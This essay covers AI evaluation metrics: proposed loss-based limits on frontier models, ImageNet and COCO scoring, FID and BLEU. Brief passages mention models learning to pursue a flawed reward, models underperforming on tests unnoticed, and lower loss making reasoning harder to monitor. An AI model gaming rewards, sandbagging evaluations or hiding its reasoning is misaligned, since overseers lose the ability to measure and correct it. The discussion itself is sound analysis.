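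Under the proposal, each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached some milestone. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Pachocki chose loss because it sums up a broad range of abilities in one number, does not saturate as benchmarks do, and can warn of abilities that nobody has tested for yet. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward.

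However, the warning would be vague. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The 0.68 to 0.70 window comes from extending a pattern in OpenAI's past models, and no theory explains why anything in particular should happen there.

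### Two scales

Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the release, published Anthropic's losses in return, and called loss an excellent research tool. On Anthropic's scale, Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023. Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, had 0.237, and an unreleased model reached 0.225 in November 2026.

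These numbers can't be meaningfully compared with OpenAI's 0.76, even though they look far better. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so readers can compare only the shapes of the curves.

Even the shapes of the two companies' loss curves should be compared with care. OpenAI's loss fell by 23% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra (0.761), and Anthropic's fell by 24% from Claude 1 to Fable 5.2. We can learn little from this similarity, because each company's test text has its own unpredictable part, which makes some loss unavoidable. Nobody knows how much of OpenAI's loss is unavoidable. If it is 0.6, the avoidable part fell by 59%, but if it is only 0.2, the avoidable part fell by 29%.

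O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects that loss varies with tokenizer design, vocabulary size and the choice of text, even between equally capable models. The first two are easier to fix, since the companies could report bits per character or byte. OpenAI's own chart may have this problem. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for the change from GPT-4's tokenizer to GPT-4o's, which had a vocabulary about twice as large. If the concern is right, the later models' losses per token look too high, and the chart understates the progress between the two.

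Choosing the test text is harder. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, pointed out that recent models train more heavily on code, so a test on code may exaggerate how much they have improved in general. Ivanov, of the research group Aether, has evidence that this matters less than one might fear. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tested 19 models from various developers, all open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. The test text was newer than anything the models had trained on, and included web pages, code and a miscellaneous mix, with three datasets in each category. After a correction for tokenizers, perplexities on the three categories correlated strongly. Results on single datasets agreed less consistently, so a shared test should average over several.

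Rival laboratories could therefore share a scale. A neutral party could collect fresh text and keep it secret until test day, much as the National Bureau of Standards did with speech recordings, then compute each model's bits per byte. The laboratories would have to let that party run their base models, which they do not release, or trust one another to run the test honestly.

Rival laboratories would also have to reveal where they stand. In November, the evaluation group METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, strongly suspected that the missing evidence included losses, though he had no inside information. A month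 later Anthropic published its losses, so this obstacle was smaller than it had seemed, at least after a rival had done so first.

### The missing half of training

Kaplan also objects that pretraining loss describes the model before reinforcement learning, which produced much of the progress since 2024. This objection would apply even if everybody used the same text. Measuring the finished model instead would not solve the problem, because reinforcement learning teaches the model to produce good answers and often makes it worse at predicting ordinary text.

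To show how much loss leaves out, Kaplan compared it with a capability index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic adapted its index from one by the research organization Epoch AI. The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the method, item response theory, which comes from educational testing. Each model m has an ability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

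score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A computer finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. The method does not require every model to take every test, and when models saturate one benchmark, harder ones can extend the scale. The numbers themselves are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Four OpenAI models show the problem. Two are conventional chatbots. The other two, o1 and o3, are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained with heavy reinforcement learning to work through a question before answering.

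| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |

GPT-4o and o1 have practically the same loss, but their index scores differ by about 15 points. GPT-4.5 has both a clearly lower loss and a clearly lower index score than o3. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable.

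Anthropic has an interest in this argument and computed its own index, but Epoch AI's independently published scores, in the last column, show the same order. Epoch AI's margins of error for GPT-4.5 (131.4 to 139.3) and o3 (143.9 to 148.9) do not overlap. Claude models follow the pattern too. According to 机器之心, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, while their scores on Anthropic's index rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

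Kaplan concludes, in a passage that Faisal quotes, that loss usually provides "a lower bound on model capabilities" but not an upper one. A low loss is good evidence that a model is at least fairly capable, but a model with a high loss may be capable too if later training improved it a great deal.

Pachocki had already conceded part of this in his post, where he noted that step-by-step reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity. He also mentioned other measurements alongside loss in his proposal. Kaplan's examples are strongest as objections to a limit based on loss alone.

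### A sudden fall in 2026

The loss data also became evidence about how fast AI is advancing. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed 13 OpenAI models for METR. They fitted two connected straight lines to the losses and estimated from the data where the lines met. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. The fit excluded OpenAI's newest internal model, whose loss is lower still at 0.732. If computing power keeps growing at a steady rate, a power law like the one from 2020 predicts that the yearly drop will slowly shrink, with no such acceleration.

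Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took OpenAI's data as confirmation that pretraining still brings gains, which many people had come to doubt. The size of the acceleration is less certain. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspected the curve's shape was a measurement artifact, and that OpenAI admits the test set is small. Mowshowitz thinks an artifact is possible but unlikely.

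In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous LessWrong user gw (2026) argues for a more mundane explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep part would be OpenAI catching up after an abnormally slow period.

Anthropic's figures provide a partial check on OpenAI's, because they come from different models and a different test set. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.018 a year between March 2023 and February 2025, and by about 0.043 a year between April and November 2026, so its progress also sped up, but by a factor of between two and three. (The last point is an unreleased model, which makes the recent rate look somewhat faster than public releases alone would.) OpenAI's speedup is therefore unlikely to be purely an artifact of its test set. Anthropic's smaller speedup also fits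 the idea that part of OpenAI's sevenfold increase was recovery from its own earlier trouble.

The capability indices did not speed up to match, though they had sped up earlier, while OpenAI's losses hardly moved. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models and reinforcement learning were taking off. Mowshowitz notes how little the loss differs between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, yet Epoch AI's index puts them 26 points apart. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a reason METR has suggested for the recent mismatch. Models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs, and this may affect the indices and the loss differently. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says its note received less review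 than its usual reports.

### How much would a limit slow things down?

Ivanov's study attaches a number to Kaplan's objection. If every model had to keep the same perplexity, how quickly would models still improve? Ivanov took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. A regression predicted each finished model's score on Epoch AI's index from its base model's log-perplexity and its release date:

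index = a + b × (log-perplexity) + c × (release date)

The coefficient c, the yearly improvement among models with equal perplexity, was 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at fixed perplexity was 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%). The regression explained 90% of the variation in scores.

GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are about 13 points apart on the same index. Models cover that gap in just under a year at 13.3 points a year, and in about 22 months at 6.9 points a year.

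Ivanov concludes that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to the leading companies, which is far from certain. The developers of the 19 models could split their effort between pretraining and later training. Under a cap, companies would put all of that effort into reinforcement learning and other later training, so models could improve faster than 6.9 points a year. But open-weight developers can train on the outputs of stronger models, which a company with the strongest model can't do, and that would make progress at fixed perplexity slower at the frontier than in Ivanov's sample.

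Halving the speed of progress would still be a large effect, and Ivanov points out that it might even be the right amount. Limiting loss could therefore still be worthwhile, although the estimate implies that a cap on loss would not cap capability.

### When a high score is an advantage

Researchers want a low perplexity, and the formula for expected loss means they can get one on unseen text only by predicting better. A company under a limit based on perplexity would want its perplexity to look high, and the formula doesn't prevent that, because making worse predictions is easy. In Ivanov's deliberately silly example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable.

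Kaplan's examples, as 机器之心 reports them, are more realistic. A developer could change how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining, train on an additional objective, or let the format of its training data diverge from the test's format. Each of these could raise the measured loss without making the finished model worse. This might happen even if the developer doesn't intend it. Customers do not pay for a low pretraining loss, so once a high one has advantages, engineers have little reason to prevent it.

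A capability index is harder to lower deliberately, because the company would have to sell a worse product or hide what its model can do. Kaplan argues that an auditor is more likely to catch the second. This protection is weaker for a model that the company uses only internally, because no customers would notice if it underperformed on tests. An index is also measured only after the training that a limit may be meant to prevent, and the result depends on how hard the testers try. Anthropic's comparison tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one.

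A limit on loss could also redirect research toward something worse. Kaplan expects companies would apply more reinforcement learning to smaller base models. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a flawed reward in even one can teach a model to pursue the score instead of the task. Anthropic's models with stronger pretraining also behaved somewhat better in its automated audits, though Kaplan calls this preliminary. Kaplan acknowledges a serious argument for a limit. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

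The alternative, a threshold on training computation, is already in law and also has problems. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act identify the most advanced models partly by whether developers used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train them. McCandlish disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable at the time, fell below that threshold. Better algorithms had made it obsolete without anyone trying to evade it. Kaplan regards loss as a much better indicator of capability than training computation, so OpenAI's proposal would improve on existing law in this respect.

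Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, list tests for a definition meant to slow AI development. They were writing about limits on computing power, but the same tests apply to loss. Restricting what the definition covers must substantially slow progress, and must still do so after companies adjust or relabel their work to avoid the rule. Experts must also mostly agree on how the rule applies in a given case. With a common test text, experts would mostly agree on how to apply a limit on loss. If Ivanov's estimate carries over, the limit would also substantially slow progress while companies behaved as they do now. It would probably stop doing so once they adapted, unless inspectors could watch the training itself.

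Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access to unreleased models, which both OpenAI and Anthropic have promised. Anthropic has also begun to publish figures on how much AI speeds up AI research. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of research done by AI, the oversight of AI agents, and the division of computing power. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly argues that AI's share of the work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of model performance.

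Loss can serve as a warning if it gives only a lower bound on capability, because a sharp fall is then reason enough to test a model more carefully. To serve as a limit, it must give an upper bound, because regulators have to be able to assume that a model within the limit is not too capable. The case of o3 shows that loss did not give an upper bound even when OpenAI had no limit to avoid.

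## What exactly did computer vision agree on?

Unlike a language model's test text, a photograph doesn't come with an answer, so researchers in computer vision, who build programs that interpret images, had to get people to label each picture. The labels they could afford largely determined which metrics they could use.

Computer vision researchers agreed most completely on how to measure image classification, in which a program names what a picture shows. In object detection, where the program must also locate each object, they agreed on a metric but kept changing its definition. They even came to share a metric for image generation, which has no right answer.

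### From handwritten digits to ImageNet

Early on, many groups tested their programs on pictures they had collected themselves, which made their results hard to compare. MNIST gave them a common test for handwritten digits, and Freiesleben and Zezulka call it a proving ground for new techniques. Caltech 101, one of the first standard datasets for recognizing many kinds of object, followed in 2004. Researchers usually trained on only 15 to 30 pictures from each of its 101 categories. Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues point out in *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge* that a good score on Caltech 101 was weak evidence that a program would work on ordinary photographs, because the dataset's pictures had little clutter and people had aligned the objects by hand.

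Everingham's group ran PASCAL VOC, an annual competition that began in 2005 with four object categories and had twenty by 2007. For the 2007 test they used pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr because nobody had taken those to test software. In earlier datasets "person" had practically meant "pedestrian", but people in Flickr photos also rode horses and sat on buses. The organizers released the test answers in the first year, and some entrants tried many settings and reported only the best result. The organizers then withheld the answers until each contest was over and accepted one result per method. This was close to DARPA's common task method, although the organizers had no research contracts to award.

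The ImageNet challenge, which ran from 2010 to 2017, was much larger than PASCAL VOC. In its first year it had 1,461,406 images in 1,000 categories, while PASCAL VOC had 19,737 images in 20. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) explains that a small group of annotators could no longer label all the images, so the organizers hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks.

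### Why five guesses?

PASCAL VOC's annotators marked every object that belonged to one of the twenty categories, but ImageNet's organizers could manage only one label per picture. When they later built a smaller dataset for object detection, they calculated that asking whether each of 200 categories appeared in each of 60,000 images would take 12 million questions, 80 times the work of giving 150,000 images one label each.

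A photograph of a strawberry and an apple might therefore have only the label "strawberry". A program that answered "apple" would be right about the picture and wrong according to the ground truth. The organizers dealt with this by letting a program name up to five categories and counting it correct if any of them matched the label. For N images,

top-5 error = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ dᵢⱼ

where dᵢⱼ is 0 if the program's j-th guess for image i matches the label and 1 if it doesn't, with j running from 1 to 5. Top-1 error counts only the first guess. Suppose a program classifies four photographs. Its first guess matches the label on two of them, its fourth guess matches on another, and none of its guesses match on the last. Its top-1 error is 50% and its top-5 error is 25%.

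The extra guesses also keep some real mistakes from being counted. ImageNet has more than a hundred kinds of dog, and a program that can't tell two spaniels apart can name both.

The organizers also tried a hierarchical error, which penalized mistaking a dog for a container ship more heavily than mistaking it for another breed. Top-1, top-5 and hierarchical error all ranked the entries in the same order, which made it easier to agree on one. From 2012 the organizers therefore used only top-5, the simplest that suited their labels.

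### The result of 2012

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won with a top-5 error of 15.3%. The runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, had 26.2%. These famous figures are not quite comparable, because the Toronto team used extra training images for its best result. With only the supplied images its error was 16.4%, still almost 10 points ahead. The next three teams were within a point of one another.

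Most earlier entrants had hand-designed the features their programs looked for, such as patterns of edges, and then trained a fairly simple classifier on them. The Toronto program, now known as AlexNet, was a convolutional neural network, which learns small visual filters from the pixels and applies each one across the whole image. It had 60 million parameters and ran on graphics processors. Krizhevsky had tuned it on ImageNet for about a year.

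The vast majority of entries used convolutional networks in 2013, and almost all did in 2014, when Google's GoogLeNet won with an error of 6.7%. This was much clearer evidence than BBN's narrow win over CMU in the first speech test, because everyone had processed the same images and the gap was many times the margin of error. The dataset also helped produce the result it was used to measure. Russakovsky and colleagues credit the large supply of training data, along with faster hardware, with making it possible to learn such networks directly from images.

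### Average precision before and after COCO

A detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a confidence score. PASCAL VOC counted a box as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box was above 0.5. IoU is the area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. Each object could match only one box, so five boxes on one dog counted as one success and four errors.

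The scoring program then goes down the list of boxes, starting with the most confident. At each step it computes precision, the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall, the share of all the real objects found so far. Average precision (AP) summarizes how well precision holds up as recall rises. In 2007 PASCAL VOC defined it as

AP = (1/11) Σᵣ p(r), for r = 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 1

where p(r) is the highest precision the detector has at a recall of r or more, or zero if it never gets that far. The program computes AP separately for each category, and researchers usually report the mean.

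Suppose the test images contain two dogs. Detector A returns three boxes: one on the first dog with an IoU of 0.82, one on a bush, and one on the second dog with an IoU of 0.62. Its precision after each box is 1, 1/2 and 2/3, and its recall is 1/2, 1/2 and 1. So p(r) is 1 at the six recall levels up to 0.5 and 2/3 at the other five, which makes AP (6 + 5 × 2/3) / 11, or 0.85. Detector B returns one box for each dog, both with an IoU of 0.57, and its AP is 1.

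The metric for COCO, a dataset that Microsoft researchers and others released in 2014, uses 101 recall levels instead of 11 and averages the results over ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Detector A now gets 0.835 at the three lowest thresholds, 0.505 at the next four, where only its first box is accurate enough, and 0 at the last three. Detector B gets 1 at the two lowest thresholds and 0 at the other eight.

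| Definition of AP | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, 2007 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| PASCAL VOC, from 2010 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| COCO | 0.45 | 0.20 |

The change reverses the order of the two detectors. This was partly intended, because COCO's organizers wanted to reward more accurate boxes, as *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) explains. PASCAL VOC's change in 2010 was smaller. Everingham, Eslami and colleagues write in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge* that eleven points had been too crude to separate methods with low scores, so they began to use every point on the curve. According to *A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision* (2023), COCO's definition is now the standard, and the differences make it hard to compare a detector's scores across the two datasets.

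Neither definition is the single correct one. PASCAL VOC's organizers deliberately set their threshold low because people disagree about where to draw a box around, say, someone with outstretched arms. ImageNet's organizers estimated the average human error at about 5 pixels and relaxed the threshold for very small objects. If a box is 5 pixels too large on every side of an object 100 pixels square, its IoU is 100² / 110², or 0.83, which fails COCO's three strictest thresholds. COCO's own boxes may be more accurate, because its annotators traced the objects' outlines. AP also depends only on the order of the confidence scores, not their size. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) argues that AP therefore gives users no help in choosing a cutoff, which they need in practice.

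In segmentation, a program labels every pixel in an image. In 2007 PASCAL VOC measured the share of each category's pixels that a program labeled correctly, so a program that labeled every pixel "car" would get a perfect score on cars. To fix this, the organizers switched the next year to intersection over union (IoU), which also penalizes pixels wrongly assigned to a category.

### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

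Most ImageNet papers reported results on the validation set, whose labels were public, so researchers could check their ideas against it as often as they liked. If this had led them to exploit quirks of those images, the scores would overstate real progress. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building a new set of 10,000 images. They took Flickr photographs from around the same time as the originals and gave Mechanical Turk workers nearly the same instructions.

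Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The best model dropped from 83% to 72% in top-1 accuracy and from 96% to 90% in top-5 accuracy, which the researchers equated with about five years of progress. The models' ranking hardly changed, though. AlexNet, for example, was 64th on both tests. The main exceptions were among close competitors. The first-place model fell to third and the fourth-place model rose to first, but only 0.4 points had separated them originally.

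A straight line described the relationship well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model with 70% accuracy on the old test would get about 57.5% on the new one, and a model with 80% would get about 68.6%, so a 10-point improvement becomes 11.1 points. If researchers had mainly been fitting their models to the old images, improvements should have shrunk on new ones, because later models had been tuned more. But Recht and colleagues could not rule out that overfitting had caused about the same drop in accuracy for every model.

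They thought it more likely that the new photographs were slightly harder. They knew what share of workers had agreed that each photograph showed its labeled category. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on their main test set than on the original, but 2.1 points higher on another set they built from the photographs with the highest agreement. As far as they could tell, every label in both sets was correct, yet the choice of photographs changed accuracy by about as much as the gap between the worst and best convolutional networks that came after AlexNet.

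In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced much of the drop to the matching. The agreement figures were noisy because only about ten workers judged each photograph, so using them to choose photographs let in harder ones than intended. After correcting for this, about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. The models do still seem to have some weakness. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) trained five people to do the same task, and they did equally well on both sets, while every model did worse on the new one.

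### Are rankings enough?

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, argues from results like these that rankings are the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks. A model that scores 83% on one collection of photographs would get a different score on a slightly different collection, but its rank relative to other models is much more likely to stay the same. On this view, benchmarks could drive progress even though researchers broke the statistical rule against reusing a test set.

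Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, put this to a harder test. They built a dataset with as many categories and images per category as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could make it. They chose categories unrelated to ImageNet's, took the pictures from a web crawl, and had software label each picture from its caption without human checking. They trained nine well-known kinds of network on it from scratch, allowing each the same amount of tuning. Accuracies were roughly 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the networks ranked in exactly the same order.

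It may seem odd that a test with so many bad labels could rank models correctly. Suppose a task has two possible answers and a fraction e of the labels are wrong at random. A model with true accuracy a then has a measured accuracy of

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a

As long as e, the share of wrong labels, is below one half, a better model gets a better score. With 10% of the labels wrong, models that are really 90% and 80% accurate would score 82% and 74%. The errors narrow the gap but don't reverse it, and a larger test can make up for that. Hardt's group has proved a stronger result, which the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* summarizes. When annotators are unreliable, the best way to rank models is to collect one label per item and use any extra labels on new items rather than to double-check old ones.

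The calculation depends on the errors being random. If annotators consistently confuse two kinds of weasel, a model can learn to make the same mistake and score higher as a result. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) that about 6% of ImageNet's validation labels were wrong, and found that larger networks were more prone to reproduce such errors. With corrected labels, the small network ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50 if the mislabeled images were only somewhat more common. ImageNet's errors were too few to change that ranking, but more systematic errors might change the rankings on another benchmark.

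Hardt's claim is therefore well supported for large differences between image classifiers, but less so for the small improvements that many papers report and for data that differs from web photographs in ways ImageNot doesn't cover. Salaudeen and Hardt acknowledge earlier work in which rankings held less consistently on small, older datasets. On several datasets from practical applications, models with better ImageNet scores did not consistently perform better.

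Hardt doubts that language model rankings are as stable as ImageNet's were. Developers train language models on different and often undisclosed data, so a worse model may rank higher because it has seen more material like the test. Developers also combine many tasks into one ranking, and adding a weak model to the comparison can then change the order at the top. Even a perfectly stable ranking would not be enough for limits like those OpenAI proposed for perplexity, because a limit needs an absolute score, and absolute scores replicated poorly on ImageNet.

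### A metric for pictures with no right answer

Many different pictures can satisfy a request for a picture of a dog, so an image generator's output can't be checked against a single correct label. The usual metric is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017 in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule Converge to a Local Nash Equilibrium*. It compares a large set of generated pictures, often 50,000, with a set of real ones.

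The scoring program first feeds every picture to Inception, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and records 2,048 numbers from near the end of the network. These features describe the picture's content more usefully than its pixels do. For each set, the program computes the mean μ of the features and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which ones vary together. With r for real and g for generated,

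FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better. If there were only one feature, with standard deviation σ, the formula would reduce to

(μᵣ − μ_g)² + (σᵣ − σ_g)²

Suppose that feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in real pictures. A generator with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 1 + 1 = 2. One that produces the same realistic picture every time, with the feature always at 5, scores 0 + 4 = 4. FID therefore penalizes a lack of variety, a common failure of generators in 2017 that people looking at single pictures would miss. FID is also automatic and needs no new labels, which probably contributed as much to its popularity as its accuracy did.

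FID's faults follow from the same steps. Means and covariances do not fully describe a set of pictures. If the feature is 3 in half the real pictures and 7 in the rest, its mean is 5 and its standard deviation is 2. A generator whose feature values follow a bell curve with that mean and standard deviation has an FID of zero, even though many of its pictures have values near 5 and no real picture does. A generator that copies the real pictures also gets a perfect score. The covariance matrix contains about 2.1 million distinct numbers, so estimates from too few pictures are unreliable and tend to make FID too high. The software that resizes the pictures can also change the result, much as the spelling of "San Diego" changed early word error rates.

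A more basic problem is that Inception was trained to tell ImageNet's categories apart, not to judge whether a picture looks real. *Exposing Flaws of Generative Model Evaluation Metrics* (Stein et al., 2023) compared FID and its rivals with a large study of human judgments and found that none agreed strongly with people. FID especially underrated diffusion models, which make a picture by gradually removing noise, even though people found their pictures the most realistic. In the same year, Stability AI reported that its new generator, SDXL, had a worse FID than two of its predecessors, although people clearly preferred SDXL's pictures.

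FID also has little room left to measure progress on its most common test, generating pictures of ImageNet's categories. In 2024 a generator called VAR scored 1.73, slightly better than the 1.78 for ImageNet's own validation photographs, though this doesn't mean its pictures are more realistic than photographs.

Papers that use that test still usually report FID first in 2025 and 2026. Some also report a version that replaces Inception with DINOv2, a newer network trained on unlabeled images, as Stein's group recommended. Developers of commercial generators, which draw what a user describes, rely more on public votes between two anonymous pictures. They also use automatic tests such as GenEval, in which an object detector checks whether a picture contains, for example, the right number of apples in the right color.

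## How did machine translation adopt BLEU and then move away from it?

Translations are harder to score than labels for photographs, but easier to score than generated photographs. A sentence has too many good translations for anyone to list, but a bilingual reader can tell a good one from a bad one, so researchers can check a metric against people's judgments. Researchers at IBM published BLEU in 2002, and its scores matched those judgments well enough that nearly every paper on machine translation came to use it. By 2006 researchers had documented serious faults in BLEU, yet in 2020 most papers still used no other metric.

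### Ratings by hand

Before BLEU, measuring how good a translation program was required human judges. They usually rated fluency (how well the text read) and adequacy (how much of the meaning it kept). *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) describes the scales judges still used in 2005. English speakers who never saw the Arabic or Chinese original rated a sentence's fluency from 1 (incomprehensible) to 5 (flawless English). Then they read a human translation, called a reference, and rated how much of its meaning the program had conveyed, again from 1 to 5. Two judges rated every sentence.

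A funder can run a human evaluation once a year, but a researcher who changes a program several times a day cannot run one after every change to see whether it helped. Word error rate was not an adequate substitute because it penalizes every difference from the reference translation's wording and order, including harmless ones.

### How BLEU works

BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy) measures how many of the output's word sequences also appear in a reference. For sequences of n words, the precision is

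pₙ = (matching sequences of n words) / (all sequences of n words in the output)

BLEU counts a sequence of words as a match at most as many times as it appears in a reference. Without this rule, called clipping, the output "the the the the" would get a perfect score for single words. If the reference contains "the" twice, clipping reduces that score to 2/4.

A program could still get high precision by translating only the few words it was sure of. BLEU therefore has a brevity penalty, where c is the length of the output and r is the length of the reference:

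BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

The final score combines the penalty with the geometric mean of the precisions for one to four words:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Suppose the reference is "the cat sat on the mat today". Two programs produce these outputs:

| Output | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the cat sat on the mat | 6/6 | 5/5 | 4/4 | 3/3 | 0.846 | 0.846 |
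| a cat was sitting on the mat | 4/7 | 2/6 | 1/5 | 0/4 | 1 | 0 |

Both outputs leave out "today" but otherwise convey the meaning, so a human judge would probably rate them about equally. The paraphrase scores zero because it shares no four-word sequence with the reference and the formula multiplies the precisions. Most software now uses smoothing, which replaces a zero precision with a small number. One common version uses 1/8 here, which raises the paraphrase's score to 0.263, still less than a third of the other output's score.

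Zeros are rare because researchers add up the matches over a whole test set, often of two or three thousand sentences, before computing the precisions. (They also usually multiply the final score by 100.) The penalty for paraphrasing remains, though. It has little effect on a comparison between two systems that paraphrase about equally often, since both lose about the same amount. But if one paraphrases more, BLEU will underrate it.

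### DARPA again

BLEU's inventors showed that it agreed with human judges in ranking five Chinese-to-English systems, a very small sample, and that it could distinguish human translations from machine ones. A yearly evaluation of Arabic and Chinese translation provided further evidence. NIST, which had run the speech recognition tests, held this evaluation as part of DARPA's TIDES program and used both BLEU and human judges, so every round also tested BLEU.

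Developers soon used BLEU to tune their systems as well as to evaluate them. Statistical translation programs of the time gave each candidate translation several scores and combined them in a weighted sum. A method called minimum error rate training searched for the weights that produced the highest BLEU score on sample texts.

In NIST's 2005 evaluation of Arabic translation, judges ranked one entry first, but BLEU ranked it sixth. In one sentence, that entry had "will not attend" and "interfering" where the reference translation had "would boycott" and "meddling". The judges gave that sentence fours and fives. They gave twos and threes to a garbled version from the system that BLEU ranked second, though it matched roughly as many word sequences in the reference. Across seven entries, BLEU explained only 14% of the variation in the judges' adequacy scores. When the entry that BLEU ranked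 sixth was left out, BLEU explained 87%.

People who spoke only English had chosen among that entry's candidate phrases and edited the result. The other six entries came from fully automatic statistical systems trained on the same texts, and most had weights tuned on BLEU. Callison-Burch and colleagues therefore compared a statistical system with Systran, an automatic rule-based system. They trained the statistical system on only 1/64 of the available data, which brought its BLEU score down to just above Systran's. Three judges then rated 300 sentences that both systems had translated from French, and their ratings showed that BLEU vastly underestimated Systran's quality.

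In speech recognition, researchers who favored rules and those who favored statistics had both accepted word error rate as a fair test. BLEU was less fair to rule-based systems, because a system that learns phrases from human translations is more likely to produce the word sequences that BLEU counts. Callison-Burch and colleagues still recommended it for tracking changes to a single system, comparing similar systems and tuning weights. They also suggested revisiting some abandoned research, such as attempts to build grammar into translation systems, since researchers might have dropped it only because it did not raise BLEU scores.

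A more theoretical objection is that BLEU only loosely constrains word order. If an output has k words and b two-word sequences that match a reference translation, cutting it between every non-matching pair gives k − b pieces, which can be rearranged in (k − b)! ways without lowering the score. One 18-word output, counting punctuation, had ten such matches, which allows 8! or 40,320 arrangements. One of them begins "which will he was, when taken". No developer would build a system that scrambles sentences like this, but translations of very different quality can have the same BLEU score.

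### Why researchers kept using it

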